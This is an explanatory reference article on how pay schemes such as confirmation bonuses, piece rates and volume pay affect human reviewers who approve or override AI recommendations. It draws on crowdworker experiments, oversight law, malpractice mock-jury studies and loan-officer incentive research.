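# Paying human reviewers to confirm AI recommendations: how bonuses affect the quality of decisions

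## What does it mean to pay someone for confirming an AI recommendation?

In many organisations, an automated system recommends a decision and a person approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Recruiters do this with job applications, social networks with flagged posts, and public employment services with the profiles of unemployed people. This person, the reviewer, can confirm a recommendation (let it stand) or override it (replace or reject it). Employers pay reviewers by the hour, by the case or by the result. Under some of these arrangements, reviewers earn more by confirming than by overriding. Evidence on how much this changes their decisions comes from labour economics, experiments with AI advice and American health insurance.

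For a concrete case, take the task that Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave to 2,784 people on Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research tasks. The reviewer sees a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report. Above it stands a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and then the question whether this is correct. The reviewer compares the number with the table, or doesn't, and clicks "Correct" or "Incorrect". Some reviewers who click "Incorrect" must also type in the right value. The answer goes into the dataset and the next table appears. (There was no AI behind the suggestions. The researchers wrote them by hand, to control where the errors fell.)

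Every reviewer earned £1.95 after ten tables, regardless of their answers. Just before starting, half of them also read that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75. The researchers could promise this because experts had already worked out the right answer for every table. Employers rarely have such answers in advance. When a reviewer confirms the refusal of a benefit, nobody yet knows whether the decision is correct, and only a later appeal or audit (a check of the decision against a trusted answer) might reveal a mistake. Hours, finished cases and clicks on "confirm" are much easier to measure than accuracy, which is probably one reason why so much pay depends on them.

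### The forms of pay

| Form of pay | What it rewards | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Time at work | Checking costs the reviewer nothing and earns nothing |
| Piece rate: a fixed payment for each completed case, whatever the decision | Finishing cases | Every minute of checking lowers hourly earnings |
| Volume bonus: extra pay for reaching a number of completed or approved cases | Reaching the number | As with a piece rate, with most at stake just short of the number. If only approvals count, an override is a lost case |
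| Confirmation bonus: pay that comes only, or more often, with a confirmation | Confirming | An override forfeits the money even when it is right |
| Accuracy bonus: extra pay for decisions that later prove correct | Being right | Checking can pay, as long as somebody audits |
| Independence bonus: extra pay for a correct answer reached without accepting the AI's answer | Being right on one's own | Working the case out pays, and leaning on good advice pays less |
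| Share of savings, paid to the reviewer's employer | Lower spending by the employer's client | Reaches the reviewer indirectly, through targets, staffing and instructions |

The last row differs from the others because the reviewer may never receive the money. Suppose a firm reviews treatment requests for a health insurer and keeps part of whatever the insurer does not spend. The firm gains when its staff confirm a recommendation to refuse, and also when they override a recommendation to pay. A share of savings therefore rewards one outcome, and it works as a reward for confirming only where the system mostly recommends that outcome.

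Researchers have studied some of these forms far more than others. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI help. Of these, 83 reported a base payment and 52 a bonus. Kaur and colleagues sorted the bonuses into pay for performance (by far the most common kind, mostly measured by accuracy), pay for completing some part of the task, and pay with an element of luck. In one scheme involving luck, the researchers picked a single prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. None of these categories is pay for accepting the AI's advice. The accuracy bonuses varied a good deal. One study paid five cents for each correct label, another paid $5 to anyone above 65% accuracy, and a third added five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two cents for a wrong one. Researchers seldom explained how they chose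 the amounts, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

### Favouring confirmation without saying so

A contract can reward confirmation without mentioning it. Overriding a recommendation is usually more work than confirming it, because the reviewer has to find out what is wrong and often supply the right answer. Under a piece rate, the reviewer isn't paid for that extra work.

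Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this. Half of their reviewers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, for the same fee. These reviewers overrode the AI less often, so they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. When the analysis controlled for age, sex, attitudes and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared but the drop in overrides remained. The extra typing therefore seems to have changed which mistakes people made more than how many. The effect was small, but typing one number is also little work compared with writing a justification for a supervisor.

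Reviewers can also face scrutiny for overriding a recommendation that they would not face for confirming it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, gives a Polish example from research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022), in which no bonus was involved. Staff at job centres worked with an algorithm that profiled unemployed people, and their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm, and the authority attributes this to fear of punishment.

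Managers can also set a target for how often reviewers agree with the system or reach a particular outcome. In an invented example from the same draft, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its assessors not to side with policyholders too often. A target like this acts as a pay scheme once a bonus, a promotion or the job itself depends on it.

### Measuring the quality of the decisions

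Every reviewed case falls into one of four cells.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirms | Correct decision | Missed error |
| Reviewer overrides | Wrong override | Caught error |

Three measures follow from the table. The missed-error rate is the number of missed errors divided by the number of wrong recommendations. The wrong-override rate is the number of wrong overrides divided by the number of right recommendations. Accuracy is the number of correct decisions plus caught errors, divided by the total number of cases. Beck and colleagues use the same three measures and call the first two undercorrection and overcorrection. As a simplification, overriding a wrong recommendation counts as a caught error here even if the reviewer replaces it with another wrong answer.

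Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and three reviewers each review all 1,000. The reviewers' habits are invented but plausible.

| | Confirms everything | Checks with care | Checks with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 100) | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Errors missed (of 100) | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong overrides (of 900) | 0 | 45 | 108 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91.5% | 87.2% |
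| Share of cases confirmed | 100% | 89.5% | 81.2% |

The reviewer who confirms everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. That is simply the system's own accuracy, and the organisation would have had the same decisions without a reviewer. Careful checking removes most of the system's errors but raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The suspicious reviewer catches the most errors but has the lowest accuracy.

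Whether the suspicious reviewer is the worst of the three depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with confirming everything, this reviewer prevents 80 missed errors but makes 108 wrong overrides, which does less harm overall if a missed error is more than 1.35 times as harmful as a wrong override. Many people would put the ratio far higher where a missed error leaves a sick person without treatment and a wrong override leads to an unnecessary payment. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, and so does a bonus based on it.

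Agreement targets can force reviewers to accept wrong recommendations. With the same figures, a perfect reviewer would confirm 900 cases. If the employer asks for 95% agreement, the reviewer can override at most 50, so at least 50 wrong recommendations must stand, however skilled or conscientious the reviewer is. An accuracy bonus can also fail if its threshold is too low. A bonus for accuracy above 65%, like the one in Kaur and colleagues' review, would go to a reviewer who confirms all 1,000 cases without reading them.

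The frequency of errors matters just as much when interpreting experiments. Beck and colleagues scored their reviewers on seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion, so confirming everything would have produced an accuracy of 43%. Under any bonus for accuracy, a reviewer who agreed blindly would do poorly there but fairly well in an office where the system is right nine times out of ten. An experiment with many wrong suggestions can therefore overstate how much an accuracy bonus would encourage checking at work.

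### Automation bias and overreliance

People accept wrong recommendations even when they have no financial reason to, a tendency usually called automation bias. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes it as overestimating how well algorithms perform and accepting their output as true too quickly, sometimes against one's own knowledge or observations. The opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, is to distrust an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate.

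Overreliance is a narrower idea. It means accepting AI advice when the person's own judgement would have been better. A missed error is overreliance only if the reviewer would have got the case right alone, so measuring it requires knowing what people decide without the AI. The Dutch authority describes a technique that would provide this comparison, in which assessors make several decisions before they see any output and the organisation then compares the two sets.

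There is some evidence of a general disposition to trust AI. Among Beck and colleagues' participants who had earlier completed a survey about AI, those who viewed it favourably missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may partly explain the result. Knowledge also mattered. Reviewers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the counting rules to spot. Many of those who missed the hardest errors had probably looked but not known what to look for.

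A reviewer may therefore confirm a wrong recommendation out of trust, out of ignorance, or because checking does not pay, and all three cases fall in the same cell of the table. The right remedy depends on the reason. Training about automation bias might help a reviewer who trusts the system too much, but it would do little for one who already suspects that the recommendation is wrong and has a daily quota to meet.

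### Why there is a human sign-off at all

Organisations employ human reviewers partly for legal reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The restriction does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so organisations have a motive to employ a reviewer even if they expect the reviewer to contribute little. In guidelines that the Dutch authority quotes, European regulators warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

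Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for the rest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

What counts as meaningful human involvement is less settled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, lists five conditions in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision when this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant data into account. These conditions apply to every decision about a person,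 so occasional spot checks are not enough. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO's report on recruitment, describes a hiring manager who was trained to review all candidates but reads only the "green" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to confirm them.

The five conditions do not include targets or pay. In its draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority names daily minimums and commercial targets as reasons why assessors "may not have or take enough time", and tells organisations to ask whether such a minimum exists, but it does not discuss bonuses. The final version followed in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's short summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for manageable workloads, genuine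 authority to override and monitoring of override rates. A bonus for the eightieth case of the day should probably worry a regulator at least as much as a minimum of eighty cases, since both give reviewers a reason to spend less time checking each case.

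## Why would a bonus for confirming change what a reviewer does?

Checking a recommendation takes time and attention, and it changes the outcome only if the recommendation is wrong. Even without a bonus, a reviewer who can confirm in two seconds may reasonably wonder whether checking is worth the effort. A bonus for confirming gives the reviewer less reason to check.

### Accepting advice that one could beat

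Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts an AI's answer or ignores it and solves the task alone. They wanted to train AI systems that work well with such a person. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used the same model to study pay. In their version, a correct decision earns a reward γ and a wrong one incurs a penalty β. Solving the task takes effort worth λ, whatever the result, while accepting the AI's answer takes none.

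| | Final answer is correct | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Solve the task alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right, and P_H the probability that the person would be right alone. The expected values are:

- Accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI(γ + β) − β
- Solving: P_H(γ + β) − β − λ

A rational person accepts when accepting is worth at least as much as solving. The β on each side cancels, and dividing by γ + β leaves

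P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Without the last term, people would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as they were, but the last term lowers that threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents, a wrong one costs 50 cents and the effort is worth 5 cents. Someone who would be right 90% of the time then accepts any answer with at least an 85% chance of being right. If the reward and penalty are only 5 cents each, the threshold falls to 40%, so the same person accepts some answers that are more likely wrong than right. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a person who never makes a mistake. With a reward and a penalty of 1 and effort valued at 0.5, even this person accepts every answer in which the AI's confidence is at least 75%.

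The model assumes that the AI's stated confidence is accurate and that the person believes it, so Holstein and colleagues conclude that overreliance can arise "even under perfect information". The gap narrows as the stakes rise and closes only when effort is no burden to the person.

Whether this is a problem depends on who suffers from a mistake. Bansal and colleagues count the person's effort as a loss to the whole team, so in their model the shortcut is the right choice for the team as well. If a right answer is worth only one dollar more than a wrong one, nobody should spend five cents to raise the chance of a right answer by less than five percentage points. But a reviewer who confirms the refusal of a medical treatment may have a dollar at stake while the patient has far more. The shortcut is still rational for the reviewer, but the patient suffers from the mistakes it causes.

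### Adding a confirmation bonus

Neither paper includes a confirmation bonus or an audit. (Holstein and colleagues went on to test a bonus for the opposite behaviour, solving the task independently.) The extension below, which adds both, is this reference's own. It uses five quantities:

- S = γ + β, the difference for the reviewer between being right and being wrong in an audited case
- e, the AI's error rate
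- a, the share of decisions that somebody audits
- b, the confirmation bonus
- λ, the cost of checking

Suppose a reviewer who checks a recommendation always finds any error in it, and a reviewer who doesn't check confirms it. Reviewers get the bonus for every confirmation, but they are rewarded or penalized for accuracy only in audited cases.

A reviewer who confirms without checking always collects b. An audited case brings γ if the recommendation was right and costs β if it was wrong. The expected value is

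b + a(1 − e)γ − aeβ, or b + aγ − aeS.

A reviewer who checks confirms the right recommendations and overrides the wrong ones. Every decision is then correct, so audits bring in aγ on average. The bonus arrives only in the 1 − e of cases where the recommendation was right, and the effort is due every time. The expected value is

(1 − e)b + aγ − λ.

Subtracting the value of confirming blindly from the value of checking removes aγ and most of the bonus. What remains is aeS − eb − λ. Checking therefore pays only if

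e(aS − b) > λ.

Checking makes a difference only in the fraction e of cases where the AI is wrong. In those cases, the reviewer gives up b but gains S if an audit follows. The reviewer bears the cost of checking, λ, in every case.

Let S be $1 and λ $0.05, and suppose that the employer audits everything.

| AI's error rate | Confirmation bonus | Expected gain from a check, e(aS − b) | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
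|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | $0.10 | $0.05 | Yes |
| 10% | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.05 | Yes |
| 10% | $0.60 | $0.04 | $0.05 | No |
| 4% | none | $0.04 | $0.05 | No |

At an error rate of 10%, this reviewer stops checking once the bonus exceeds 50 cents. Below that, the bonus appears harmless, although it has already reduced the net gain from each check. A group of reviewers would react more gradually, because some people check faster or mind it less than others. Without a bonus, everyone whose cost of checking is below 10 cents checks. A 20-cent bonus lowers that limit to 8 cents, and a 60-cent bonus lowers it to 4. An experiment with a small bonus might therefore find almost no effect even if a larger one would do real damage.

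The cost of checking also depends on the rest of the reviewer's pay. A reviewer who earns a piece rate of 10 cents per case and can confirm a case in 30 seconds can make $12 an hour, so each minute spent checking costs 20 cents in lost earnings. If S is $1 and every decision is audited, checking pays only when the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. An ordinary piece rate can therefore discourage checking as much as a large confirmation bonus.

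### Confirming a known error

So far the reviewer has acted on whatever the check revealed. A large enough bonus changes that too. Suppose the reviewer has already found that a recommendation is wrong. Overriding it is worth aγ. Confirming it anyway is worth b − aβ, since the bonus is certain and the penalty comes only with an audit. Confirming is the better choice when

b > aS.

In the example, the bonus must exceed $1 to change what the reviewer does if the employer audits every decision, but only 10 cents if it audits one in ten.

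Once a reviewer has seen an error, the effort of checking no longer affects the decision to correct it. A reviewer who planned to confirm regardless would not have made that effort, so this situation should arise mainly with errors that are visible at a glance. A clearer display or a better-organised case file lowers λ and may help a reviewer who confirms blindly, but it won't help one who has seen the error and would lose money by correcting it.

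### Paying for one part of the job

Some parts of a reviewer's work are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs of this kind in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. If an employer pays for only one part of the work, employees have a reason to shift effort towards it and away from the rest. Their model can explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist and staff respond strongly to incentive pay. A strong response is a disadvantage if it draws effort away from something that nobody measures.

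A reviewer's job has many such dimensions. Besides deciding correctly, a good reviewer writes reasons that an appeal panel can follow, asks for missing documents, and tells the developers when the same error keeps turning up. The inequality covers only the choice between checking and not checking. According to multitask theory, a confirmation bonus can also draw effort away from duties that no audit of final decisions would cover. Accuracy bonuses can have the same effect. A reviewer paid for correct decisions but not for explanations may well decide correctly and leave the reasons blank.

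This is an argument for paying a plain hourly wage. The argument is weaker when reviewers don't care about the work, because those who find checking tedious can skip it without losing pay.

### Better AI, less checking

Improving the AI also weakens the reviewer's incentive to check. With the same figures and no bonus, an AI that is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases makes 100 errors. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer, who catches them all. If developers reduce the error rate to 4%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so all 40 errors go through and the organisation's decisions are worse than before. Real reviewers do not switch from always checking to never checking at a precise error rate, so the change would be more gradual in practice. A confirmation bonus raises the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile, from 5% without a bonus to 6.25% with a bonus of 20 cents and 12.5% with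 one of 60 cents in this example.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer deciding whether a person or an AI should have the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employer may also need the person to put effort into finding out which option is best. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to give the person authority, invest less in the AI's reliability, and adopt an AI that may be biased. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the research (2020) compared the danger of people not making this effort to falling "asleep at the wheel".

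The paper's contribution is to treat the error rate as something the employer chooses with the reviewer's behaviour in mind. Still, a deliberately worse AI would be hard to defend to the people whose applications it gets wrong. Raising S in the inequality restores the motive to check just as well, without making anyone's recommendation worse.

### The extra cost of being wrong alone

Money is only one reason to agree with a recommendation. Many people would rather make a mistake by following a system's advice than by going against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this preference. In one example, a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and must then jail or release a defendant. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have caused no trouble or by releasing someone who reoffends or fails to appear. The model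 assigns a loss to each mistake and adds a personal loss that the judge bears only if the mistake went against the recommendation.

For example, suppose a needless jailing counts as a loss of 1 and a bad release as a loss of 3. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the judge suffers an additional loss of 4 for a bad release if the algorithm had recommended jail. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge then releases only people whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. The judge has already used the algorithm's information to estimate the risk, so the extra caution adds no information and only makes the judge disregard some of what they learned in the courtroom.

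McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when a judge has more to lose personally by disagreeing with the algorithm, agreement never falls and decisions never improve. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse results than giving none. The distortion disappears when the judge is certain of the right answer and can be largest in noisy cases where nobody can be sure. They suggest that the algorithm withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

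This personal cost differs from a confirmation bonus, which the reviewer loses with every override, right or wrong. A penalty for wrong overrides wouldn't affect a reviewer whose checks never fail, but real checks leave doubt, so a reviewer has to decide how sure to be before overriding. Let q be the reviewer's probability, after looking at the case, that the recommendation is wrong, and let D be the extra penalty for a wrong override. If the employer audits every case, overriding pays when (2q − 1)S > b + (1 − q)D. This condition, too, is this reference's own. With S at $1, the required certainty is as follows.

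| Confirmation bonus | Extra penalty for a wrong override | How sure the reviewer must be before overriding |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | more than 50% |
| $0.20 | none | more than 60% |
| $0.60 | none | more than 80% |
| none | $1 | more than 67% |
| none | $10 | more than 92% |

A threat of serious trouble can therefore lead reviewers to suppress more of their doubts than a generous bonus would. The Polish job-centre advisers faced roughly this kind of threat, although they expected to have to explain their correct overrides as well.

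### Legal risk as an unpaid incentive to agree

For doctors, the extra penalty may come from a jury. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports on experiments with mock juries in malpractice cases. In the main study, from June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in the brain on a scan and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Some participants read a version without AI, and the rest read that an AI had either missed the problem too or found it.

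| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

The radiologist was wrong in every version, and the AI was right whenever the two disagreed. The study therefore measured the penalty for a wrong override, which is D in the condition above. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, no patient is injured and there is normally no lawsuit. But radiologists have to decide before they know whether the AI is right, so the risk of a lawsuit can still push them towards agreeing with it.

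The size of this pressure is less clear. Suppose a radiologist orders a further scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 5%, and a missed bleed is costly to the radiologist only if it leads to a lost lawsuit. If an AI flag raises the chance of losing from 50% to 72.9%, a miss becomes about 46% more costly. By McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, the threshold for a further scan then falls from 5% to about 3.5%. The radiologist would order more scans but would not follow the AI every time. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, told Axios that he worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order follow-up tests that patients may not need. The experiment recorded what members of the public thought of a written case, and did not test whether radiologists give in to an AI more often as a result.

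Agreeing with the AI seems to protect doctors much less when the AI has found nothing. Half of the participants still sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, only about six percentage points fewer than when no AI was involved. That share fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. Bettelheim reports that figures on the AI's errors made jurors more lenient towards doctors generally. Part of the penalty may come from a belief that the AI is hardly ever wrong, which a defence lawyer could challenge.

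An older experiment also suggests that agreeing with the AI is safer. Researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many believe.

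Legal risk can also encourage checking, however. In a later preprint from Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a hypothetical malpractice case. They were almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit thus has a reason to read the scan twice, if the hospital allows the time.

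The American Medical Association wants to remove the penalty by law. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the association's delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation. Such a law would lower D. It could also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan, unless protection required evidence that the doctor had checked the scan.

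### What the model leaves out

Reviewers on a flat fee do check recommendations, although the inequality alone implies that they never should. Beck and colleagues' reviewers caught well over half of the misspelt numbers, which would have been impossible if the half of them without an accuracy bonus had confirmed everything unread.

Professional pride is one likely reason. Someone who would feel bad about approving a wrong refusal has a personal stake on top of S. If avoiding that feeling is worth a dollar to the reviewer and the error rate is 10%, the 60-cent bonus in the example no longer stops them from checking, because the expected gain rises from 4 cents to 14. The same bonus might therefore have little effect on a conscientious doctor and a large one on somebody labelling pictures for an hour. But pride may change. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which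 working with AI often improved people's performance but could also lower their intrinsic motivation. A reviewer who has come to see the job as clicking "confirm" may be easier to sway with a bonus.

A reviewer may check recommendations because a reputation for catching errors can win promotion or the trust of colleagues. A crowdworker may check simply to avoid having work rejected. But where managers regard overrides as obstruction, concern for reputation favours confirming.

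The least realistic assumption is that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only a share d of the errors and raises no false alarms, the gain from checking shrinks to d × e(aS − b). Beck and colleagues' reviewers caught only 31% of the hardest errors, though that figure includes people who never looked, so it probably understates what a careful check would find. If d were 31%, the expected gain at an error rate of 10% would fall from 10 cents to about 3, less than the 5 cents a check costs. Reviewers who cannot recognise an error have little financial reason to look for one, even without a confirmation bonus. Training could change that by raising d, as long as b stays below aS.

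## What happened when people were paid by the number of approvals?

Economists studied payment by the unit long before people were paid to review AI recommendations. The best-known case is Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields and moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay And Productivity*, estimated that output rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. The final version, published in 2000, put the gain at 44% per worker. The data covered about 3,000 workers over 19 months, according to ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*, which reprints part of the study.

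About half of the gain came from the average installer fitting more windshields. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, because the most productive installers became less likely to leave and the company found it easier to hire others like them. Profits rose as well.

Quality held up when Safelite paid installers per windshield, despite the incentive to rush, because a badly fitted windshield soon shows and the company could trace it to the installer. A bad approval is harder to catch. A loan that will never be repaid looks like any other loan for months, and by then the person who approved it has collected the bonus. Piece rates may also have a less welcome effect on who stays in approval work than they had at Safelite. They would presumably suit people who confirm quickly, so careful reviewers might be the ones to leave. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect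 a change in who stays.

### Replacing a salary with volume pay

Banks have often paid loan officers by the volume of loans they make. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a large American bank that tried this in 2005 with about half of its small-business loan officers in New England, while the rest stayed on a fixed salary. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over two years. An officer's group depended on which of two old personnel systems held their records. Assignment wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike in 2004.

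Officers in the pilot kept 80% of their salary and could earn a bonus on top. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Officers lost the right to the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

The bank wanted its officers to find new customers. The number and quality of applications did not rise, but the officers approved a larger share of them. They made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. In 17.4% of the pilot group's loans, the bank lent more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. Decisions, which had taken roughly 40 days, came about three days sooner.

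The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year was 4.3% for the salaried officers in 2005 and 1.2 percentage points higher under volume pay, a relative increase of 28%. The paper's abstract gives 24%, which matches the unadjusted rise from 4.2% to 5.2%. The additional loans were probably worse than this average suggests. Suppose the bank would otherwise have made 100 loans, of which 4.3 defaulted. Under volume pay it made 131, of which about 7.2 (5.5%) defaulted. If the first 100 were no worse than before, the other 31 defaulted at a rate of about 9%. The true rate is likely to be somewhat lower, because lending larger amounts also contributed to the defaults.

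The result most relevant to reviewing AI recommendations is that volume pay changed what officers based their decisions on. Officers had both hard information, which is recorded facts and numbers such as a credit score from an outside agency, and soft information, which is what they learned from interviewing the applicant and couldn't easily put in a form. They summed up their own opinion in a risk rating from 1 to 10. Under volume pay, the outside credit scores counted for nearly twice as much in approval decisions, while the weight of the officer's own rating fell by two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

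The approved loans looked as sound on paper as before, but defaults rose. Agarwal and Ben-David infer from this that officers had stopped acting on bad signs that did not appear in the numbers, though the researchers had no record of what officers noticed in the interviews. The explanation is plausible, and the behaviour resembles overreliance because officers on volume pay gave more weight to the credit score, which is an automated assessment, and less to their own judgement.

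The 5% rule did not prevent this, perhaps because the applications seemed fine to reviewers who looked through the files. The bank's risk managers, who were following the pilot monthly, noticed the defaults. Early in 2006 they recommended ending the scheme, and the bank put everyone back on a salary.

The bonus rewarded larger loans and faster decisions as well as more approvals, so the pilot can't show what a simple fee per approval would have done.

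### Paying for approvals or for repayment

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, came closer to testing such a fee. They asked loan officers from Indian commercial banks to assess real small-business loan applications in a computer laboratory. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session had six files: four loans that the borrowers had repaid on time, one that had gone bad, and one application that the lender had declined. The officers did not know this ratio. The 206 officers made more than 14,000 decisions.

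The researchers randomly varied the pay from session to session. In the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. A stricter scheme paid officers for approving loans that performed and deducted money for approving loans that defaulted. An approval scheme paid them for every loan they approved, whether or not it defaulted. The amounts were meaningful to the participants, who could expect to earn about 1.5 times the median officer's hourly wage.

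When officers were paid by the number of approvals, they approved more loans, the average quality of those loans was lower, and the lender's profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size compared with the baseline. Under the stricter scheme, which paid for repayment, officers spotted more of the bad loans and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, while approvals fell only slightly.

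In some sessions, officers could read two sections of a file for free and paid 3 rupees for each further section from an allowance, keeping whatever they did not spend. This fee corresponds directly to λ, the cost of checking in the earlier model. Under the approval scheme, an officer interested only in money would buy no extra sections and approve every file. The officers examined the files less than under the other schemes, but they did not approve everything. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers were protecting their careers or reputations, even in an experiment.

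Approval pay also affected how the officers rated risk. They filled in a risk assessment for each application, which had no bearing on their pay, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions would not review it. Officers who earned more by approving still rated loans of the same quality as safer, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Cole and colleagues think the pay changed how the officers perceived risk, though some officers may just have wanted the rating to match the decision. Either way, an employer who judged the loans by these ratings could conclude that the officers on approval pay were choosing safer borrowers.

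A bank that bases bonuses on loan repayment can't pay them until it knows whether borrowers have repaid. To imitate this delay, the researchers sometimes paid the officers three months late. This reduced checking effort by 5% to 14% and weakened both the benefits of the stricter scheme and the harm done by paying for approvals. In practice, though, only bonuses for repayment have to be delayed, because an employer can count approvals on the day they happen.

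### The end of the month

Pay for volume often comes with a deadline. In *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, Tzioumis and Gee (2013) used daily records from an American commercial bank whose mortgage officers had to meet a minimum monthly quota. Output rose sharply towards the end of the month, when the bank assessed the quota. The officers seem to have met the quota partly by approving borderline applications, so an applicant's chances may have depended on the date and on how many mortgages the officer still needed. Unlike the time limits on patent examiners, this pressure is strongest on certain days, so a monthly average can hide it.

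Adding a penalty for bad loans changes what loan officers do as the deadline approaches. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examines a large international bank that rewarded loan volume but withheld the bonus from officers with too many defaults. Officers at risk of losing it looked for more new business and watched their existing borrowers more closely, especially near the end of the month. New loans lower the default rate, at least for a while, and a phone call may persuade a late borrower to pay. A reviewer who has confirmed a wrong refusal usually can't repair the decision in similar ways.

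### Changing the data until the loan passed

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank where an automated rating decided which consumer loans officers could make, whereas people in the studies above decided for themselves whether to approve. Some economists had hoped that such a system would solve the problem of badly motivated loan officers by removing their discretion. The data cover 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010.

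An officer typed in the applicant's details and requested a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined an outside credit score, personal data such as age, the history of any account or loan at the bank, and a financial score based on income, expenses, assets and debts. If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection or add a favourable opinion, but could change the details and request another rating.

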